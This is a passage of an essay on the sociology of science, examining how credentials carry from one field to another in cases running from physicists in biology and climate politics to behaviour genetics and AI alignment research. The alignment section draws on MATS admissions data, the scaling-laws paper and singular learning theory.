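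Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, explains how such authority worked in Washington. A long-serving congressional staffer told her that Congress couldn't distinguish real science from junk because the supposed experts "all wear white lab coats". Opponents of climate policy relied on only about ten scientists. A group of energy companies planning an advertising campaign in 1991 called for "a spokesman from the scientific community" in its strategy documents. A scientist willing to fill that role was valuable regardless of what climatologists thought of his work.

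The 1998 petition campaign shows how much influence a title could carry. Seitz sent tens of thousands of American scientists a letter asking them to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The letter came with an article formatted like those in the National Academy's own journal, although no journal had reviewed it. Many recipients called the Academy to ask whether it had turned against the theory of global warming.

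More than 15,000 people signed the petition. Senator Chuck Hagel told a hearing that nearly all of them had the training to evaluate climate data, but Lahsen found very few with credentials in climate science. Critics had also added false names, including the Spice Girls singer Geri Halliwell with the title "Dr.", to show that nobody was checking.

Climate scientists acknowledged some dissenters' expertise. Lahsen mentions Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose opponents recognized his competence. He had earned his standing by working on problems that atmospheric scientists cared about, and he kept much of it while disagreeing with most of them. Lahsen also cautions that dissenters aren't necessarily wrong and notes that scientists who question a consensus can be useful.

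Scholars also disagree about the physicists' motives. In a 2008 article, whose abstract Pielke (2008) reproduced in *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen*, Lahsen suggested that the three were defending their idea of science and of themselves as a physicist elite, at a time when environmental concerns were challenging both. Physicists had dominated science advice after the Second World War, so on this account the men were trying to preserve their own standing. Oreskes and Conway put more weight on politics, arguing that the men had fought communism all their lives and saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. Both explanations imply that the physicists had little reason to seek the approval of climate scientists.

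Later cases are similar. When the Princeton physicist William Happer compared the climate consensus to Nazi propaganda, eight climate scientists at his university published a letter about errors made by his circle. He later advised the White House. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose Steven Koonin, a theoretical physicist and former government official, and four others to write a review that questioned the dangers of greenhouse gases.

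Two of his co-authors, John Christy and Roy Spencer, had different credentials, because they had built one of the main satellite records of atmospheric temperature. In *Melange à Trois*, Gavin Schmidt (2025) answered the three with a list of earlier criticisms. But Schmidt's fellow climate scientists also compare their models with Spencer and Christy's record every year, even though they dispute what the two men conclude from it.

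### The missing failures

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. Of 1,000 papers by scientists who moved as far as Hill and colleagues' scale goes, about 22 will be hits, compared with 74 of 1,000 by scientists who stayed close to their earlier research. A historian who starts from the hits will find 22 successful papers by outsiders and may never hear of the other 978.

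Even the figure of 22 is probably too high for the work scientists attempt, because Hill and colleagues could count only published papers. They found that work far from its authors' expertise was also less likely to be published. The admissions study avoids part of this problem because it includes rejected applicants.

Another way to find failures is to follow successful movers into their next field. *Origins of molecular neurobiology* (2005) describes how physicists who had helped to create molecular biology, including Delbrück, Crick and Seymour Benzer, later turned to the nervous system. By then they were far more famous than when they first changed fields, and presumably just as talented.

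Their results varied. Benzer bred fruit flies with altered behaviour, and in 1971 he and Ronald Konopka identified a gene that controls the flies' daily rhythm. Delbrück spent more than two decades on a fungus that grows towards light, hoping it would do for the study of the senses what phages had done for genetics, but it didn't. Crick worked on consciousness for much of his last 25 years. He helped make it a respectable subject for neuroscientists, but he found nothing comparable to the structure of DNA. Anyone who knew only these men's first moves would overestimate what a brilliant physicist can do in a new science.

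Selection can also work in the other direction, making physicists in the climate debate look worse than they are. A physicist who succeeds in climate science soon becomes known as a climate scientist. James Hansen, whose 1988 testimony to Congress made global warming front-page news, trained in physics and astronomy and began by studying the atmosphere of Venus, but few people think of him as a physicist who changed fields. The public therefore hears "physicist" used mostly for those who never gained a reputation as anything else.

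### Success inside the field and influence outside it

| | Molecular biology | Econophysics | Climate debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the physicists brought | Mathematical and X-ray methods, the prestige of physics, in Szilard's case personal fame | Models and statistics from physics | High office, honours, contacts in Washington |
| Who judged them | Geneticists and biochemists | Physicists and banks | Journalists and politicians |
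| What they gained | Posts, prizes and a new discipline | Physics careers and jobs in finance, little recognition from economists | Publicity and political influence, little recognition from climate scientists |

The most eminent group gained the least standing among the specialists, so the amount of capital doesn't explain the differences. The physicists who succeeded in biology did new work on a question biologists already wanted to answer, in a form biologists could check. Economists care about extreme price changes, so econophysicists partly met the first condition, but they sent most of their work to other physicists. The founders of the Marshall Institute criticised a conclusion climate scientists had reached and offered no research in its place.

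Insiders also made a difference. Muller asked for help, Luria shared the experiment and Gabaix co-wrote the theory. Among doctoral applicants, those with a recommender from the target discipline faced a much smaller penalty. An insider can tell a newcomer which problems are already solved and assure colleagues that the newcomer's paper is worth their time.

Influence outside science has different requirements. The audience has to control something the scientist wants, such as airtime or a government post, and it has to want what she offers. It may be unable to judge her work, as in Congress, or it may judge the work by its own standard, as banks do. Banks lose money when a model is wrong, but a politician who wants a reason to delay a treaty loses very little if his expert is wrong.

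The students a newcomer attracts are a sign of which kind of influence the newcomer has. Delbrück's summer course trained a generation of biologists, while econophysicists train their successors in physics departments. Lahsen followed the American climate debate for ten years and interviewed more than a hundred scientists. In a passage from her 2008 article, quoted in *On Why They Deny* (bigcitylib, 2008), she reported that the dissenters had trouble attracting new PhDs and that few people had joined the most committed sceptics since the late 1980s. Young scientists need approval from specialists to get jobs, and a famous ally in Washington couldn't provide that approval.

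Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, went from publicly criticising some climate research to doing climate research himself. He doubted that the records of global temperature were reliable, and in 2010 he co-founded a project, Berkeley Earth, to analyse them again. His team used data from far more weather stations than earlier groups had, and tested whether growing cities or badly placed thermometers had distorted the trend. They found that the warming was real, and in 2012 Muller announced that humans were almost entirely responsible for it.

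Some climate scientists said they had known this for years. But they could use the new record, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change included it among the temperature datasets in its 2021 report. Muller's agreement with the consensus can't be the only reason the record was used, since climate scientists also use Spencer and Christy's data.

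## What sets the value of credentials in a field that mixes disciplines?

Physicists who moved into biology or economics met specialists who already had their own standards. Some fields have no single group like this. Their members come from several disciplines and may disagree about whose training matters most.

In *Field Analysis and Interdisciplinary Science* (2011), the sociologist Aaron Panofsky adapted Bourdieu's theory to these mixed fields, where no single discipline's capital is the only kind that counts. People in a mixed field compete for several kinds of scientific capital at once, and over the exchange rates between them. Panofsky thinks mixed fields differ from ordinary disciplines only in degree, since every discipline has some members who mainly want recognition outside it.

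His example is behaviour genetics, the study of how genes influence traits such as intelligence, mental illness and drinking. He interviewed 36 behaviour geneticists, critics and commentators, attended professional meetings, and read the field's publications and archives.

### An inside-out field

Behaviour geneticists and neuroscientists both come from many disciplines, but hundreds of universities have neuroscience departments that train and hire neuroscientists, while behaviour geneticists have no departments of their own. They mostly work as psychologists, psychiatrists or biologists, and their careers depend on colleagues in those disciplines. Panofsky compares the field to an archipelago whose islands trade with each other while each keeps its own ties to a mainland. Members from different disciplines often collaborate and cite each other.

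Panofsky calls behaviour genetics an "inside out" field because most members care more about recognition from other fields than about recognition from rivals within their own. One leading psychologist wanted to persuade other psychologists that they could use the field's methods without being geneticists. A minority, mostly animal researchers, wanted behaviour geneticists to argue more with each other and build stronger institutions. When a mouse researcher proposed a joint meeting of three societies, everyone called it a nice idea, but nobody got back to the researcher.

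In a later interview with Public Seminar, Panofsky recalled that readers of his drafts kept asking whether behaviour genetics was really a field. He came to think that its loose organisation explained why the same controversies had lasted for about 60 years. But the controversies may also have kept the field loosely organised by driving away people who might have committed to it.

### Four exchange rates

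Panofsky asked how far each of four groups could turn its work in behaviour genetics into recognition at home.

Among behaviour geneticists, **psychologists** did best, partly because their colleagues disagreed with them. Psychology had a long-running debate about nature and nurture, and behaviour geneticists gained attention by attacking the mainstream view. They applied genetic methods to almost everything, including divorce, religiosity and television watching. Later they worked with psychologists who studied the environment, offering them data on twins and adopted people. Critics continued to object, but each criticism gave behaviour geneticists a reason to write another paper or grant application.

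Among psychiatrists, the value of expertise in genetics rose and then fell. When one British researcher took up psychiatric genetics in the 1970s, a well-known social psychiatrist told him it was an extraordinary thing to want to do. Studies of twins and families then helped advocates of biological explanations win control of psychiatry. After that, genetics no longer set a psychiatrist apart, and psychiatrists wanted treatments. The geneticists among them promised to find the genes behind major disorders, but other researchers could not replicate several celebrated findings about bipolar disorder. Panofsky writes that these geneticists had used scientific capital "on credit". His account ends before much larger studies linked over a hundred regions of the genome to schizophrenia, so their standing may have recovered.

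Molecular geneticists found behaviour useful for publicity. Daniel Koshland, the editor of *Science*, argued in editorials that the Human Genome Project, the effort to sequence human DNA, would help society deal with mental illness and deviant behaviour. But few molecular geneticists studied behaviour themselves. Panofsky cites a survey of 166 links between genes and traits that had each appeared in more than one publication. Only 20 concerned behaviour, and all 20 involved psychiatric disorders.

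Geneticists had spent decades distancing themselves from eugenics, while some behaviour geneticists claimed that genes explained racial differences in IQ. Many geneticists also thought behaviour too hard to define and measure. The field's notoriety attracted a few. Dean Hamer, who was bored with cancer genetics, published a study of a supposed gay gene in 1993 and went on to write popular books.

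Animal researchers did worst, even though they could run experiments that nobody can do on people, such as disabling a gene in a mouse to see how its behaviour changes. Many neuroscientists ran similar experiments but avoided the label "behaviour genetics" and the field's meetings. One animal researcher deliberately described his subject as genes that affect memory, rather than genes for intelligence. Another was dismayed when people cited her work on mating in fruit flies as evidence that racial mixing reduces fertility. The value of her work therefore depended partly on how other people used the field's name.

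Panofsky's ranking covers one field and depends mainly on how people described their prospects. He did not try to measure these exchange rates with citations, grants or posts. He also studied how well people could use capital from the mixed field in their home disciplines, which is the reverse of bringing credentials into a new field. The leadership of behaviour genetics is better evidence of what newcomers' old credentials are worth.

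### Who led the field?

Panofsky found that psychologists led behaviour genetics. They were the largest group among the 39 elected presidents of the Behavior Genetics Association. If credentials from harder sciences brought authority, we would expect molecular geneticists and other biologists to have led the field instead.

| Group | Presidents | Value of their work in other fields |
|---|---|---|
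| Psychologists | 18 | Highest |
| Animal researchers | 11 | Lowest |
| Psychology combined with another group | 5 | Not ranked |
| Molecular geneticists | 3 | Third |
| Psychiatrists | 2 | Second |

Research on humans also dominated the field's main textbooks and edited collections. When Panofsky asked people to map the field, those who studied humans tended to forget the animal researchers or mention them as an afterthought.

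Panofsky concludes that the groups with the best exchange rates had the most power within the field. The psychologists fit this pattern well, but the other groups' presidencies don't. Animal researchers held more than twice as many as psychiatrists and molecular geneticists combined, partly because psychiatrists founded their own society in 1992 and most geneticists stayed with the American Society of Human Genetics. Psychologists may also have won the presidency so often because they had more members, but Panofsky gives no membership figures by discipline.

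These results count against a simple status gradient, though a defender could reply that molecular geneticists hardly tried to lead the field. The prestige of genetics did have some effect, because psychologists used it to appeal to colleagues who wanted their own work to be "harder". Keller similarly thought that biologists had borrowed the authority of physics. A science's prestige may sometimes help people who import its methods more than it helps its own members.

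### Why the animal researchers stayed

The animal researchers' work in behaviour genetics earned them the least standing in other fields, but they were often the field's most committed members. Strong loyalty to behaviour genetics could hurt the other groups in their home disciplines. The animal researchers had less to lose, and much of the standing they had earned counted only within behaviour genetics, so they had a reason to strengthen the field and to recruit neuroscientists who would value experiments like theirs.

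Panofsky also attributes their loyalty to illusio, their belief in the field's questions, and to habitus, which would have made it hard to find a new scientific identity and a new audience. Selection could produce the same pattern, since some animal researchers left and those who stayed were probably the most committed. Separating these explanations would require following animal researchers from the start of their careers. If Panofsky is right, their commitment should grow as their attempts to win recognition elsewhere fail.

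### How exchange shaped the research

A behaviour geneticist who wants recognition from many kinds of psychologists needs methods that work on many kinds of traits. Twin studies are a good example. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of a trait's variation that goes with genetic differences, is

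heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

Suppose identical twins' scores on a personality test correlate at 0.70 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.45. The heritability is then twice the difference, 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The same calculation works for hours of television, and the researcher doesn't need to know which genes are involved. The researcher does have to assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins'.

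To understand a trait, geneticists might first estimate its heritability, then look for genetic markers, isolate the gene and work out what it does. Panofsky found that behaviour geneticists typically estimated heritability and then moved on to another trait or population. He attributes this partly to the need for portable results.

Behaviour geneticists also took their definitions of traits from the psychologists and psychiatrists they worked with. They studied IQ extensively but did almost no research on rival ideas of intelligence, such as Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences. The field's first textbook, from 1960, had covered reflexes and perception, which later researchers largely dropped. Critics complained that some animal researchers exaggerated how similar their work was to human studies, for example by treating tail twitching in mice as a guide to human aggression.

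Convenience could explain some of this without any competition for recognition, since giving twins a questionnaire is easier than tracing the effects of a gene. Panofsky accepts that such difficulties matter but thinks researchers could have overcome them if they had been allied with other kinds of psychologists.

### Spaces between fields

Panofsky's behaviour geneticists had home disciplines to judge them, but other experts work in areas where nobody has that power. Gil Eyal, who had complained that field theory explains relations between fields poorly, wrote the chapter "Spaces Between Fields" for *Bourdieu and Historical Analysis*. An earlier review, *From the Sociology of Intellectuals to the Sociology of Interventions* (Eyal and Buchholz, 2010), described research on "fuzzy zones of contact and overlap" between science and politics, where people develop kinds of expertise that belong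 to both.

*Strategic positioning*, a study of policy researchers, cites terrorism studies and international development as examples of areas with no agreed way to decide who is an expert. People in these areas compete by using the symbolic resources of several fields. A former general and a professor of psychology might both claim to understand terrorism, and neither could have the other disqualified. The value of their credentials would depend heavily on whether they were addressing ministers, journalists or other researchers, as it did for the founders of the Marshall Institute.

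### Exchange between unequal disciplines

Exchange can also be one-sided. *Field Theory and Interdisciplinarity* (Steinmetz, 2017) compared relations between historians and sociologists in twentieth-century Germany and France. Germany had 120 full professors of history in 1930, but only 34 chairs of sociology by 1933. Several scholars with history doctorates obtained sociology chairs, but most historians wanted nothing to do with sociology. The few historians who took a social-scientific approach mostly taught in economics faculties.

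This looks like a status gradient, with history as the higher field, but historians also had political and intellectual objections to sociology. Many disliked the concept of society, which they associated with disorder, and rejected the search for historical laws. Sociologists admired historical methods because most of the founders of their field came from disciplines that used them.

Steinmetz argues that exchange is most fruitful when the two sides have roughly equal power and learn from each other over time. One of his best examples is the interwar exchange between French sociologists and the historians around the journal *Annales*. The SSRC essay mentions that the historian Marc Bloch helped the sociologist Maurice Halbwachs develop his idea of collective memory, and that sociology offered the historians ways to think about comparison and causes. Both groups were in insecure positions,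 so neither could easily dictate to the other.

Steinmetz adds autonomy as a condition because equality between the disciplines wasn't enough in Nazi Germany. Historians and sociologists there worked together on fairly equal terms and turned historians' attention from statesmen to ordinary people, but they bent their ideas to fit Nazi ideology.

The evidence for his claim is limited. He judged for himself which exchanges were fruitful, and his other main example of success is the group around Bourdieu, whose theory he uses. A fruitful exchange is also different from a favourable exchange rate. The historians who obtained sociology chairs benefited from an unequal relationship, regardless of its effect on the quality of research.

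Steinmetz also points out that members of the same discipline seek allies in different fields. Leading American sociologists tend to look to economics and the natural sciences, while less powerful ones prefer history, anthropology and philosophy. An economics doctorate might therefore impress some sociologists and irritate others.

### Carrying genetics into social science

Social sciences have differed in how they received genetics. Shostak and Beckfield (2015), in *Making a Case for Genetics*, examined a selection of articles, mostly published since 2008, in economics, political science and sociology. Each discipline had "genetics entrepreneurs", social scientists who tried to persuade their colleagues that genetics could answer the discipline's own questions.

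Economists mostly accepted that genetics had a place in their research. The main exception was a paper that linked countries' genetic diversity to their economic success, and its first critics were geneticists and paleoanthropologists rather than economists.

Political scientists argued much more. In 2005 a twin study in one of their leading journals found that political attitudes were partly heritable. Three years later, researchers reported that two genes predicted whether people voted, but they could not replicate one of their main findings. Critics attacked the statistics and the way such studies defined political behaviour.

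Sociologists had resisted biological explanations for about a century. Some who took up genetics therefore reversed the usual argument, saying that geneticists needed sociology because the effects of genes depend on social conditions that sociologists know how to measure. One study found that Americans with a genetic tendency to smoke did so less in states with higher tobacco taxes. Many of these sociologists also published in genetics journals, which Shostak and Beckfield found to be unusual among social scientists. In Bourdieu's terms, they were trying to raise the exchange rate of sociological capital in genetics.

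Shostak and Beckfield found the least controversy over genetic methods in economics, the most cited of the three disciplines. If lower-status disciplines were simply more welcoming, the least controversy would have been in sociology, which is the least cited. But economists who didn't object may have been indifferent rather than impressed. The entrepreneurs were also mostly social scientists already, so their experience is better evidence of the value of genetic methods than of the value of a geneticist's credentials.

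### Conditions that change the exchange rate

These cases suggest several conditions that researchers could check in other mixed fields, perhaps including AI alignment.

| Condition | When the rate should be higher | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Specialists can apply the newcomers' methods to their own questions and data | Count papers that use the methods by people without the newcomers' training |
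| Scarcity | Few people in the field can do similar work | Compare newcomers' grants and posts before and after the methods become common |
| Reputation | Scandals and broken promises have not damaged the newcomers' group | Track the citations and invitations of uninvolved members before and after a scandal |
| Threat | Newcomers don't claim to replace the specialists' explanations | Compare how several fields receive the same method |
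| Control | People who already respect the newcomers' credentials decide on posts and money | Record the backgrounds of funders and hiring committees |
| Bargaining power | The field has fewer posts and less money than the newcomers' discipline | Compare hiring and citations in both directions |

The conditions can conflict. Psychologists who used genetics did well even though they threatened their colleagues' explanations, because the dispute brought them attention and many people found their methods useful. Threat may therefore lower the value of newcomers' credentials only when specialists can keep them out of journals and jobs. The evidence for scarcity comes mainly from the psychiatrists, whose promises also failed, so it is hard to separate the effect of scarcity from that of the failed promises.

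A discipline's rank could still matter in addition to these conditions. Researchers could test this by comparing newcomers who bring the same skill from differently ranked disciplines, such as a physicist and a geographer who both build statistical models. If the field's specialists give the physicist more credit for equally good work, and neither discipline controls the field's money or has a worse reputation for scandal, that would be evidence that rank has its own effect.

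## Do physicists and mathematicians have outsized influence on AI alignment research?

Physicists helped found Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and some people who work on AI alignment want the field to recruit many more physicists. But two of the field's most influential figures have no university degree. It is therefore unclear whether a physics doctorate helps people get into alignment research or whether hardly anyone in the field asks about doctorates.

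### What would count as outsized?

Here, a person or group has outsized influence if they have more than their contributions to the field's own problems would earn. Holding a large share of senior posts isn't enough to show this. If physicists made up 10% of alignment researchers but had done 25% of the best work, they would have earned 25% of the senior posts. To show that their influence was outsized, someone would have to compare them with other researchers whose work was equally good.

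Even the physicists' share of the field is hard to establish. The researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* had most often studied computer science or mathematics, but they weren't a random sample. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. In a survey of that size, a discipline that supplied a tenth of the field would have only about a dozen respondents, too few to compare reliably with other disciplines.

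Citations are a poor guide too, because much of the field's work appears outside journals. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that posts on the online forum LessWrong were the most common type of publication by former fellows of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A physicist who still writes for journals would look more influential in a citation database than a colleague who posts equally good work on the forum.

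Physicists hold some important posts in AI alignment, but so do people from other disciplines. Kidd, the co-director of MATS, finished a physics doctorate in 2022. The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2015 started one of the first grant programmes for AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the field's major donors, studied physics. Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley, is a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the subject, is a philosopher.

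Kidd also recalls someone in the field commenting that a physics PhD and three years of running a successful effective altruism group did not qualify a person to do AI safety research. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that supplies much of the field's money.

### How much does outside experience count?

MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, has produced the closest thing to a measurement of how much standing in another field counts in alignment research. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026) then analysed how it had chosen them.

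MATS scored applicants for experimental research on research skills (50%), technical ability (35%) and soft skills (15%). It multiplied the research skills part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant.

Suppose two applicants each earn 4 points for research skills, one in a directly relevant area and one in a distant area. The second applicant's 4 points count as 2.4, and since research skills are half of the total, her total is 0.8 points lower. Mathematics is only 7% of the total, so even a 3-point advantage in mathematics would add just 0.21 points.

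The formula's discount depends on how close a researcher's earlier work is to alignment, whatever the discipline, and there is no bonus for coming from a prestigious field. A physicist who had studied how neural networks learn might lose nothing, while one who had studied black holes probably would lose something.

Mentors made the final choices and didn't have to follow the formula. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares the formula's weights with the weights that would have best predicted whether at least one mentor ranked each of 480 applicants for a place.

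| Part of the score | Weight in the formula | Weight that best fits mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Mathematics | 7.0% | 23.4% |
| Soft skills | 15.0% | 4.7% |

Mathematics predicted the mentors' choices more than three times as strongly as its weight in the formula implied. The individual weights are uncertain, because mentors ranked only 65 of these applicants and applicants skilled in one area tend to be skilled in others. The new weights were also only slightly better overall. A randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one 71% of the time with the new weights and 67% with the old ones.

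The preference for mathematics came mostly from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that interpretability applicants with a mathematics score one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked. Mathematics made little difference for research on controlling and overseeing AI systems, where the figure was 1.2, or for tests of dangerous capabilities, where it was 0.9.

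Mentors seem to have valued mathematics more because it was useful than because it impressed them. Interpretability researchers work with large matrices and need linear algebra every day. If mathematics had simply impressed mentors, as it did some of Eriksson's readers, it should have helped applicants in every area.

MATS had no mentor ratings for the 2026 fellows when it did the analysis in May, so the analysis could not show whether the mathematically skilled applicants became better researchers. For three earlier groups, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in later ratings. No single feature, including level of education, was a strong predictor in all three groups.

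MATS reports that high scores on a coding test predicted who was admitted to its program but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. That may be partly because most of those admitted had done well on the test, leaving little variation to study. Still, mentors could be overvaluing mathematics in the same way without knowing it.

References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. Doctoral applicants who changed disciplines also did much better with a recommender from their new discipline. A recommendation from someone in the field may well help an outsider more than a distinguished record in another field.

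### Physicists and the scaling laws

The most powerful physicists in alignment research entered it through research on how to make AI systems more capable. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University. Sam McCandlish also had a doctorate in theoretical physics, and Dario Amodei had studied physics before writing a doctoral thesis in biophysics. In January 2020 they and seven co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, published a paper on how the performance of language models depends on their size, training data and computing power.

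They measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. When data and computing power weren't the limiting factor, loss fell with the number of parameters N, the adjustable numbers in the model, according to a power law:

loss = (constant / N)^0.076

Making a model ten times larger, measured in parameters, lowers its loss by about 16% (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). The same rule held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could use small models to predict the loss of a much larger one.

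Physicists look for power laws in systems as different as magnets and earthquakes, so their habitus may have helped them here. But a physics background wasn't essential, since a group at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar curves in 2017.

The prestige of physics doesn't seem to have done much for the paper at first. A commenter on Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) recalls that hardly anyone noticed the paper when it came out. This is one person's memory, but it fits the way the result gained authority. Other laboratories could train larger models and check its predictions. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the paper had recommended too little data for a given size of model, and companies adopted the correction despite the original authors' standing.

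Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei thus earned strictly scientific authority in machine learning. They left OpenAI with several colleagues and in 2021 founded Anthropic, where Amodei became chief executive and Kaplan chief science officer. In 2024 Kaplan also took over from McCandlish as the officer responsible for the company's policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards. These posts carry considerable institutional authority over alignment research, because Anthropic employs many alignment researchers and decides what they can study with its models.

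Some of their influence also comes from their work on alignment. Amodei co-wrote an influential list of safety problems in 2016. Kaplan was the senior author of a 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Other researchers could also test that method.

The most plausible case for outsized influence rests on the founders' power as employers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (trying to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders have moved the field further than their arguments alone would have. But their power came from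 building a successful company, and a computer scientist in the same position would have had it too. Physics contributed indirectly, by giving them skills that helped them build the company.

### Mathematicians and singular learning theory

Mathematicians have had a smaller influence through singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s. In a neural network, many parameter settings can produce exactly the same behaviour, whereas textbook statistics usually assumes that changing a model's parameters changes what the model does. Watanabe used algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, to work out how models with this property learn.

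One of his main results compares possible solutions by a quantity called free energy. For a large number of training examples n, it is approximately

free energy = nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss of the solution and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its effective complexity. Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible setting by how well it explains the data, favours the solution with the lowest free energy.

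Suppose a complex solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, while a simple one has a loss of 0.12 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 445 and 189, so the simple solution is preferred even though it is less accurate. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,576 and 12,115, so the complex solution is preferred. As the number of examples grows, the preferred solution therefore changes abruptly at some point, much as water freezes at a particular temperature.

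Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, helped bring the theory to alignment. He and others founded the research organisation Timaeus in 2023. They hope to detect the stages at which a network acquires new abilities or dispositions during training, ideally before it shows them in its behaviour. They have also developed ways to estimate the learning coefficient in real language models.

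The main scientific doubt is how much of the theory, which describes Bayesian learning, carries over to networks that engineers train by adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Experiments can help settle this. It would be a sign that the theory had earned its influence if interpretability researchers without a background in algebraic geometry used it because it helped them find things they had missed with their own tools.

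### Influence without a degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who didn't attend high school or university, had no scientific standing in another field when he began writing about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer traces modern alignment research to his work and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers say they entered the field because of his essays, and even his Harry Potter fan fiction.

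Bourdieu expected the founder of a new field to bring capital from a higher-ranked one, so Yudkowsky is a clear exception. But his institute used mathematics heavily. It recruited mathematicians and worked on what it called agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoners and how they make decisions. Like the psychologists who used genetics, Yudkowsky could draw on a prestigious field's methods without belonging to it.

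Chris Olah left university without a degree and became one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, first at Google and OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. His reputation comes from detailed studies of what individual parts of a neural network do. *TastyBench*, a project to measure how well AI models choose experiments, takes its idea of "research taste" partly from him, a small sign that others use his standards to judge research.

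A lack of credentials thus hasn't kept people out of the field's top ranks. But Yudkowsky entered when the field barely existed, and Olah's work was easy to inspect. An unknown newcomer today has to get past 2,000 other applicants, and a physics doctorate could still help with that.

### How far do alignment researchers agree?

Outside credentials should matter most where specialists have trouble judging the work itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence on whether this is the case in AI safety, because testing whether AI models could judge research proposals required first finding out whether people could.

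Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and four researchers scored every proposal from 1 to 5. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. Baig and colleagues counted how often researchers in the other pair preferred the same proposal. Guessing would produce agreement 50% of the time.

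| Judgements included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, where the researcher was strongly confident | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

The last row describes the finished test of 92 pairs. The 77% is an estimate, because often no second researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best AI model matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time.

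The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases. Across all the judgements, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by tossing coins, and discussion helped only when they ended up confident.

The researchers' disagreement is only limited evidence that their field lacks standards. Most of the early comparisons were between proposals that the same model had written for the same question, and these may have differed little in quality. The researchers were also fairly new to the field. Cole's more experienced reviewers disagreed a lot about physics too, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a field lacks standards. A fair comparison would put physicists through the same procedure.

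MATS has found some consistency in its own field's judgements. Its applicants could take a test in which they evaluated an imaginary research project. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. The test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the main application score did, but the two scores had almost no correlation (0.03) among applicants who had already passed the earlier stages.

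### An insular field

Alignment researchers come from several disciplines. Most of Panofsky's behaviour geneticists needed recognition from the disciplines that employed them, but many alignment researchers work for AI companies or nonprofits set up to study AI safety, and can build a career without impressing a physics or computer science department. Student clubs, career advisers, online forums and prize competitions introduce newcomers to shared ideas about what is important.

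Transformer describes the resulting field as insular. Close friends and partners often work at the same few organisations, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One large donor, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Even researchers who work in alignment have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong.

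When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. A better reason is that publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even fast conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI.

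Insularity and autonomy can look alike, but they have different effects. Number theorists exclude most outsiders because outsiders can't produce proofs that survive criticism. A group that admits people because its members know them may exclude someone whose work would have survived criticism, and may also miss criticism from outsiders. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability rediscover methods that language processing already had.

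Alignment research also depends heavily on outside powers. Companies control access to the most capable models, and a former OpenAI employee told *Transformer* that communications and legal staff there searched papers for anything unflattering. By Bourdieu's measure, the field has little autonomy, although its researchers deal mostly with one another. That should make institutional authority especially valuable and help eminent outsiders more with donors and executives than with researchers, who seem to put more trust in people they know.

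### Should the field recruit physicists?

In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the best-known case for recruiting physicists. He compares most of his colleagues to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks the field rewards people for tackling easy problems, whether or not the answers would help keep a powerful AI system safe.

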